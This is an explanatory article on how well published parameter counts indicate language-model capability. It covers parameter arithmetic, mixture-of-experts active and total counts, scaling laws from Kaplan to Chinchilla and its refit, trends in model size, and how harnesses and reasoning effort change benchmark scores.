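# How far disclosed parameter counts indicate the capability of frontier AI models

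## What is a parameter count?

A parameter, which engineers also call a weight, is one of the numerical values inside an AI model that training adjusts. A parameter count is the number of these values in a model. For some years, it was the usual shorthand for how powerful a language model was. Most leading developers no longer publish parameter counts for their best models, but the figures still appear in announcements, leaks and outside estimates. The same model can have more than one parameter count, depending on what is included. Whether a count indicates much about capability depends partly on this choice. Capability here means what a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks.

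### Counting the parameters of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are roughly a word or part of a word long. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers that each alter it. The length of the list is called the model's width. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

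The model alters these lists mostly by matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a list of 12,288 numbers by a 12,288 × 12,288 grid of values to produce another list of the same length. Each value in the grid is a parameter. The values start random. During training, a program feeds text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

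Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the bookkeeping for the standard design. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each token separately. Attention has four grids of width × width. The feed-forward part stretches the list to four times its length and shrinks it back, which takes two grids of 4 × width² each. That makes twelve times width² per layer:

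parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The number of parameters in each layer is about 12 times the square of the width, or 1.81 billion, so 96 layers have about 173.9 billion. The embedding table, which holds a starting list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, adds about 0.6 billion if the vocabulary has the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used. The total is about 174.5 billion, close to the published 175.0 billion.

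The same arithmetic works for the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. This gives 85 million parameters in the layers and 39 million in the embeddings, close to the published total of 125 million. Embeddings make up almost a third of this model, but only about a third of one percent of the full GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their definition of model size because doing so gave cleaner trend lines, so the "size" in a scaling law (a fitted formula that relates prediction error to size, data and computation) is not always the advertised size. The difference is negligible for very large models of this design.

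### Total and active parameters

A much bigger ambiguity comes from mixture-of-experts models, which have two parameter counts. A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones that process a single token.

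The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4, for example, in October 2026. The model's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4* (Mistral AI, 2026), lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. Both counts are accurate, though they differ by a factor of twenty. According to an Austrian news report, news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with a shared expert that is always active. If the 128 experts are all the same size, these figures imply roughly 8 billion parameters per expert, plus about 20 billion that the model uses for every token.

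News reports often misstate this. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the 52 billion parameters as active "for each task", and The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* used "per query" for a smaller Mistral model. The model selects experts for each token, and different tokens go to different experts. A long answer may therefore use far more than 52 billion parameters, so the operator normally has to keep all one trillion available.

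The active count is also less certain than the total. At the preview on 6 October, Mistral AI's page *Mistral Large 4* listed 49 billion active parameters. By 5 November it listed 52 billion, with the total unchanged at 1.05 trillion. A change to the model could explain the difference, and so could a change in what is counted, such as whether to include the embeddings or the 1.6-billion-parameter component that handles images. The difference of about 6% is small compared with the twentyfold gap between the active and total counts.

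The table below compares Large 4 with a dense model of 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The memory columns are calculated at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter. The last column uses Kaplan and colleagues' estimate that a model performs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Operations per token |
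|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 350 GB | 175 GB | 88 GB | 350 billion |
| Dense 405-billion model | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 810 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 52 billion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 104 billion |

Large 4 needs 2.6 times the memory of the dense model but about an eighth of the arithmetic. It also does less arithmetic per token than GPT-3, though it has six times as many parameters. Which model is bigger can therefore depend on whether total or active parameters are counted, even among models from one company. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral Small 4, a later mixture-of-experts model, has 119 billion parameters in total but only 6 billion active, so it does less than half as much arithmetic per token as the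 dense 14-billion-parameter model.

### Precision and memory

The memory columns differ because a computer can store the same parameter at different levels of precision. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Reducing the precision, called quantisation, rounds the values without changing the parameter count. This saves memory but can reduce quality.

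Precision often determines which machines can run a model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the model card for Large 4's predecessor, specifies one server of Nvidia H200 or B200 chips for the 8-bit version, and allows the older H100s or A100s only at 4 bits. The 8-bit version doesn't fit on a standard server of eight H100s because its 675 billion parameters take up 675 GB and the server has 640 GB of memory.

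Model files are usually larger than the parameter count multiplied by the nominal bits per parameter. In *Mistral Large 4*, an article for a French Apple-enthusiast site, Lautier put the 4-bit version of Large 4 at about 610 GB, or roughly 4.6 bits per parameter, while the multiplication gives 525 GB. The difference is probably because compressed formats generally store scaling factors beside the rounded values and keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. The gap widens with heavier compression. Lautier listed third-party versions with a nominal 1 bit per parameter at 233 GB, compared with a calculated 131 GB, and found no public measurement of how much quality they lose.

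### From parameters to training compute

Training costs more per token than use does. After the forward pass, which produces the prediction, comes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. Two operations plus four makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of six for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the active parameter count, as Erdil (2024) also assumed in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. Using Large 4's total of one trillion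 parameters instead would overstate its training compute twentyfold.

The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. By their formula, for a model with GPT-3's width and standard attention, the omitted computation equals the counted computation at around 147,000 tokens, and Large 4 accepts up to a million. The rule still estimates the computation for training on short texts fairly well, but it can badly understate the computation for very long ones.

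### What the count fixes and what it leaves open

At a given numerical precision, a model's total parameter count determines how much storage it needs and therefore the minimum hardware that can hold it. The active count determines most of the arithmetic per token, which is part of the running cost. Running cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses per task, which no parameter count measures. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that Large 4 practically ties with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

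The count also doesn't reflect how a model was trained. GPT-3 would still have 175 billion parameters if OpenAI had trained it on a hundredth of the text, but it would be a far worse model. Between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28% to 41%, while its stated total stayed at 1.05 trillion parameters. The 28% is Mistral's own measurement, so the exact gain should be treated with some caution.

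Performance also depends on how a model is used. The released Large 4 has low, medium and high reasoning modes, which run the same parameters for less or more time before an answer. Changing the mode changes both performance and cost.

### How the count became a headline, and how to grade one

Despite these omissions, parameter count was a reasonable measure of progress in the early GPT series. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, a roughly 1,500-fold rise in two years. The models shared a basic design and had no active count separate from the total. OpenAI also trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so by the rule above their training compute rose in proportion to their size.

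The jump was also easy to report. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models after 2018 and compares GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with the 11 billion in the largest version of T5, an earlier model. A workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), says participants found it remarkable how much new ability came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Headline accounts tended to leave out the data. The training text grew about fourteenfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from 40 to 570 gigabytes, so the improvement was not due to the larger parameter count alone.

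OpenAI then withheld the size of GPT-4, and counts of very different origin now circulate side by side, often in the same chart. It helps to sort them into five grades by where they come from:

1. Countable in released weights. Anyone can download the model and add up the sizes of its grids. Large 4 reached this grade on 29 October 2026, when Mistral published the weights.
2. Stated by the developer. GPT-3's 175 billion belongs here, since OpenAI never released the weights. The published layers and width at least allow a check that the figure is consistent with the described design. Large 4 was in this grade for its three weeks as a preview.
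3. Stated by a rival. An executive at one company may give a figure for another company's model. Rivals can know things that the public does not, through shared suppliers or staff who have changed jobs, but they also have commercial reasons to shade the number.
4. Leaked. The figure comes from someone with apparent inside knowledge and without the developer's confirmation. It may be exact, garbled or out of date, and outsiders usually can't tell which.
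5. Estimated. An analyst infers the size from indirect signs. Erdil put OpenAI's GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters on the strength of its price and speed, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

The order reflects how directly an outsider can check a figure, not necessarily how accurate it is. A careful estimate can be more accurate than a bad leak. A model's total and active counts may also deserve different grades, for instance when a leak gives only the total and an analyst guesses the active count.

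Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, labels its entries by how uncertain they are. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, "confident" entries have a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely" entries a factor of 10, and "speculative" entries a factor of 31. Epoch would typically label an estimate based on a detailed leak "likely". The label reflects the least certain of a model's parameter count, training compute and training data, so a model whose parameters anyone can count may still be labelled "speculative" because nobody outside the company knows what compute or data it used for training.

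## Why did larger models usually do better?

From 2018 until about 2022, language models with more parameters were usually better, and controlled experiments supported this pattern. It held partly because most developers trained their models on similar amounts of text. When developers began to vary the amount, much smaller models began to outperform larger ones.

### The case for size

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

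For models with ample text and training time, the results followed a simple power law:

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and increasing them a hundredfold lowers it by about 30%. The returns are modest, but they held over six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off.

Design details seemed to matter much less than parameter count. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Models that did better on web pages also did better on books and Wikipedia. Larger models also needed fewer training tokens to reach any given loss.

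Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss for each amount of training compute. They found that the best size grew roughly as compute^0.73. This implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote, though they acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why any of this held.

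Developers mostly made models larger without training them on more text, so training compute rose with size, as it did within the GPT-3 family. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest dense models of the time. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) was trained on 270 billion. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, rose with size, from 78.9% for GPT-3 to 79.2% for Gopher and 80.2% for Megatron-Turing. The gaps are small, though, and GPT-3 and Gopher practically tied on Winogrande, a similar test.

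### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, suspected that all these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the training compute and varied the model size, so larger models were trained on fewer tokens. As model size increased, the loss fell and then rose, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too few tokens. The size with the lowest loss was the best for that amount of compute.

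They repeated this for nine budgets and also estimated the best size in two other ways. The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.46 to 0.50, depending on the method, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. An exponent near 0.5 means that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also roughly double its training text.

One of the three methods was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

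L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having limited parameters, which restrict the patterns a model can represent. B/D^β is the penalty for training on limited text. A larger model reduces only A/N^α.

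To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. The table applies the formula to both models. Its last two columns use the corrected constants discussed below.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Gopher, refitted | Chinchilla, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
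| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. Based on the rounded token counts, Chinchilla also used about 17% more training compute than Gopher. Cutting its text to 1.2 trillion tokens would equalise the compute and still give a predicted loss of 1.94, below Gopher's.

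A loss difference of only 0.05 came with a large difference in test results. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on HellaSwag and Winogrande.

The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which Hoffmann and colleagues found helped on its own. Chinchilla's larger training set might also have contained more of the test questions, and the comparison involved only two large training runs. Still, a smaller model also won at a much lower compute budget of 10²¹ FLOP, where a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that Kaplan and colleagues' law recommended.

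By the same projections, GPT-3 was also far too large for the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues put the best size for Gopher's compute at about 67 billion parameters. Scaling this down to GPT-3's compute gives roughly 50 billion, less than a third of GPT-3's 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter model would have been the best size for about twelve times as much compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

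Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of training length. A model measured partway through a long run therefore looked worse than it would have at the end of a run planned to be short. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had under 100 million.

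Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) suggests that the schedule mattered less than Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts. This omission makes the smallest models look much smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does. When Pearce and Song simulated models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and counted them without embeddings, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

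*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the gap to similar causes, including the uncounted computation in the last layer and the length of the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises. It also reports that Pearce and Song could reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent without lowering the learning rate, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. A large part of a dispute that shaped several years of model building may therefore have come from how researchers counted computation and set up training.

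### The refit

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also had a problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a chart in the original paper, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

They found two reasons for the difference. The published constants were rounded, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to make the predictions inaccurate. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as the original authors confirmed. Stopping early made the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, when there were probably fewer than 500.

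The refit leaves Chinchilla ahead but halves its predicted lead, from 0.06 to 0.03 before rounding. It also resolves a contradiction in the original paper, whose constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. At a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less text, so the size penalty falls by about α% and the data penalty rises by about β%. The best split is therefore the one where α × size penalty equals β × data penalty. With the original constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so it should have been even smaller and trained on more text. With the refitted constants, both are about 0.028, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter was close to ideal.

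The correction also makes size look somewhat more useful. With the original constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. With the refitted constants, a dense model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla on 300 billion tokens, using roughly seven times Chinchilla's training compute. This is far outside the range of the experiments, so the exact figure shouldn't be taken seriously, but more parameters can probably make up for less text, though very inefficiently.

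Twenty tokens per parameter is an estimate, and the best ratio can vary with the training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality text lowered it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the most widely used of the three original Chinchilla methods, which fits a parabola to each valley-shaped loss curve. The biases are especially a problem when the curves are lopsided.

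### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio minimizes the computation needed to train a model to a given loss, but a popular model may use more computation answering users than it did in training. Answering takes two operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model costs less to run on every request.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds the compute for serving users to the calculation. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with the standard amount of training, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime. The developer would use less compute overall with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training compute rises by about 29%, but the compute for serving users falls from 6 × 10²³ to 2.7 × 10²³ operations, and the total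 falls by 28%. The two models would have about the same loss, though the smaller has less than half the parameters of the larger.

The calculation uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, so the refit would change the exact saving. It also assumes that a small model keeps improving with far more text than usual. To test this assumption, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, some on as few as 10 tokens per parameter and the smallest on as many as 10,000. The loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so there is a limit to how small a developer can sensibly go.

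Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and released a 70-billion-parameter version of each. Llama 3 70B therefore had over 200 training tokens per parameter, about ten times Chinchilla's ratio. It also used around 7.5 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B.

### Scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models

All these results are for dense models. Researchers at Tencent argue in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that the dense laws don't carry over to mixture-of-experts models, because these models have more properties that can vary. Their law has five inputs: the amount of text, the total parameters, the active parameters, the number of active experts and the share of experts that process every token. They find that the best share of parameters to activate shrinks as the total grows. Mistral Large 4 is an example of a large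 model with a small active share, about 5%.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with a term for sparsity, which measures how much of a model is unused on each token. At each of five training budgets, greater sparsity raised the best total number of parameters, lowered the best number used per token and reduced the loss. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can therefore improve a model by adding parameters that most tokens don't use. Those parameters still take up memory, which a budget measured in FLOP does not include.

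Using only some of a model's parameters for each token largely explains how trillion-parameter models became affordable. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training a model with 52 billion active parameters on the same text would take about a twentieth of the compute.

Total parameter count still seems to be a better guide than active parameter count. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that total parameters alone accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance among the models tested, active parameters alone for 64%, and total parameters and sparsity together for 98%. These figures are so high only because one team trained all the models in a similar way, so they don't apply to models from different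 companies. The study also found that, for a given total, models perform better when more of their parameters are active. This is compatible with the benefits of sparsity described above, because a sparser model does better only when the developer uses the saved computation for more parameters or more training text.

The extra parameters may also help more with some tasks than others. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites findings that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning, and that knowledge questions benefit most from size while coding benefits most from data. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that the gains from more experts tend to level off on complex reasoning. If so, a very large total parameter count is a better indicator of how much a model knows than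 of how well it reasons through hard problems.

### The rise, fall and return of model size

The largest models grew quickly until GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Erdil calculated in December 2024 that if the trend had continued, the largest models would by then have had close to 10 trillion parameters. He estimated that the leading models had instead become much smaller, with 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and around 400 billion in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

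Both figures are rough, but he also had firmer evidence. Two open-weight dense models, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion), scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests. Both models would still be smaller than GPT-4 even if its reported size were several times too high.

Erdil attributed the shrinkage mainly to developers' move from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues', and to the surge in users after ChatGPT, which made cheap answers more valuable. Distillation and longer reasoning at answer time also favoured smaller models, as did synthetic training text, because a developer can spend more compute on producing each token instead of on a larger model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had anticipated some of this. In April 2023, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore,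 AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last, because the switch to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice could happen only once and better hardware would make large models cheaper to run. By 2026 models were growing again. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, about three times the size of the one it then had in service. In July, *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quoted Musk as saying that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion parameters and beat the 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok 4.5 in every respect.

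OpenAI and Anthropic also moved to larger models, though they didn't disclose the sizes. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud as part of a new, larger class. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Spud "a new pre-train", meaning that OpenAI had repeated the first and largest stage of training instead of refining an older model. He also spoke of a "big model smell", a sense that larger models understand what a user wants with less explanation.

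新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), a Chinese technology article, repeats a social media rumour of a much bigger number, 10 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also lists Spud at "about 4T tokens" in a comparison of model sizes, presumably meaning parameters.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Stated by developer |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed reports |
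| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 123 billion | Countable |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Stated by Musk |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 2 trillion | Stated by Musk during training |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 10 trillion | Rumour |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | Countable |

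The benefit of size is much clearer in total parameters than in active ones. From Mistral Large 2 to Large 4, the total rose more than eightfold, but the number of active parameters, those that process each token, fell from 123 billion to 52 billion. Musk gave a single figure for each Grok model, presumably the total.

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and he expected these models in the first half of 2025. Outsiders can't check this because the models' sizes are not public, but the little evidence about OpenAI's models points against him. 新智元 claims that every OpenAI model from o1 to GPT-5.5 used a base from the GPT-4o era. If that is right, and GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, GPT-5 was about a ninth of the size of GPT-4. The claim is unverified, and it comes from the article with the garbled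 figure for Spud. Even in late 2026, Grok 4.6 is the only model in the table with a countable or developer-stated size above 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil was probably right that larger models would return, but he expected them too soon.

He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared. This period runs into 2028, so the forecast is still open. If the 2025 models were about as large as GPT-4, as he expected, a 10-trillion-parameter Astra would be five to six times larger, which is within his limit. If GPT-5 instead had 200 billion parameters, Astra would be fifty times larger, and the forecast would already have failed for OpenAI. That second calculation relies on an estimate, an unverified claim and a rumour all being right.

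## Why can models of the same size differ so much?

Even if we knew the exact size of GPT-5 or Astra, much of its performance would remain unexplained, because a developer can change what a model does without changing its number of parameters. Some changes leave the weights unchanged and affect only the software around the model or the time it spends on an answer. Others, such as reinforcement learning, distillation and better-chosen training text, change the values of the weights but not their number. The clearest evidence comes from comparing systems with identical weights, since size can't explain any difference in their performance.

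### The harness

A language model only turns text into more text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, which is software that presents the current situation, carries out the actions the model outputs, and controls how much of its earlier work remains in the model's input.

That last function matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the research organisation ARC Prize in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games one action at a time. The model gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same set of games, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the same day in September 2026.

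With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, condenses the older parts (compaction). OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
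|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort: 62.7% was at max and 99.9% at high. At equal effort, Astra scores higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, by 36 points at max and 45 at high. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at max effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

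OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps explain the gap with an earlier experiment on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game each turn.

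OpenAI was testing its own model and changed both settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Still, ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits its launch story did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The harness doesn't explain the remaining 55-point gain. Neither model's size is public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that gain came from additional parameters.

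ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree somewhat about which harness gives the more meaningful score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. The Provider Adapter is probably more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in practice, but comparing companies requires a common harness.

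Tools can widen the difference further. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

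### Inference-time compute

A developer can also have a model do more computation with the same weights by writing more tokens before it answers. Writing ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic. The extra tokens can help because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. It can use an earlier result in later steps, or check that result and try another approach if it looks wrong.

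The same model can score differently depending on its reasoning effort. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 42 at low effort and 46 at high. Astra's score in the Standard harness rose much more, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, although Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference because every score was already near 100%. Gains from reasoning effort typically flatten as reasoning time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

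Another way to spend more computation is to run several lines of reasoning in parallel and combine or choose among them. OpenAI sells this under the name "Pro". In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is "the same underlying model" with a setting that uses parallel computation at answer time. The launch figures from OpenAI therefore give a comparison at exactly constant size:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
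|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 35.4% | 39.6% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information online | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| GDPval | Professional work tasks, share won or tied | 84.9% | 82.3% |

The mathematics gain is uncertain because it may amount to only two problems. Both percentages are consistent with a set of 48 problems, of which Pro would have solved 19 and the standard version 17. The web-search gain is larger, but the extra computation didn't help on professional tasks.

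Outside evidence supports the developer's statement that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share weights. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models about obscure facts, mainly to estimate the sizes of closed models, but also compared their mistakes. There are many ways to get an obscure fact wrong, so two separately trained models rarely give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got 41 of 400 difficult questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 23 of those 41 (56%). The average for pairs of models from different companies was 2%, and GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1 had no matching answers on the 22 questions they both got wrong.

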